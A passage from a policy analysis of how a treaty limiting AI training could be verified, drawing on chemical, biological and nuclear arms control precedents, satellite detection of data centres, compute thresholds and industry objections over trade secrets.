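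A treaty that limited AI training in the next few years would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors, employees' accounts and the companies' own records. The chemical industry's old demands for escorts, vetting and locked containers would be directly relevant.

### Objections to arms control precedents

Some critics reject the comparison with arms control because they think computing power is too ordinary to control like a weapon or a dangerous chemical. Ansari cites one who calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks controlling all of it is unrealistic. Small companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. If frontier developers could do the same, inspectors would have no single site to visit. Ansari considers this a serious challenge, but it is unclear whether the method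 can keep up with training in large data centres.

How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, but might miss smaller ones. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would need about four years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a hidden site of that size would be a slow way to cheat. The same chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in about three days. A low limit would therefore require a much wider search for hidden computers, and many more companies would have to worry about what inspectors might see.

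Another objection is that the chemical treaty may be the wrong precedent, because industry does not always support inspections. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against an inspection protocol for the biological weapons treaty, citing its trade secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method over concerns about proprietary information. The biological treaty still has no formal inspection system.

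AI developers could follow either example. Like drug companies, they spend heavily on products that a thief could copy, and they have more to lose than most makers of bulk chemicals. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept as much openness as they think the danger justifies. If so, the developers' influence would depend partly on how frightened governments were, and a serious accident might defeat a demand for secrecy that could have succeeded earlier.

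*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the best case that secrecy need not prevent a treaty. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Baker concludes that developers' concerns would be no harder to manage if someone develops a secure way to inspect chips without exposing what is on them. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that this condition is demanding. Baker also acknowledges that governments have been less willing to pay for verification in AI because they have treated its dangers as less urgent.

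Baker recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, as nuclear inspectors did when they moved from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. Developers could learn from experience whether their secrets were safe, as chemical companies did from trial inspections. But a weak system can last too long. Early nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and governments greatly strengthened inspections only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.
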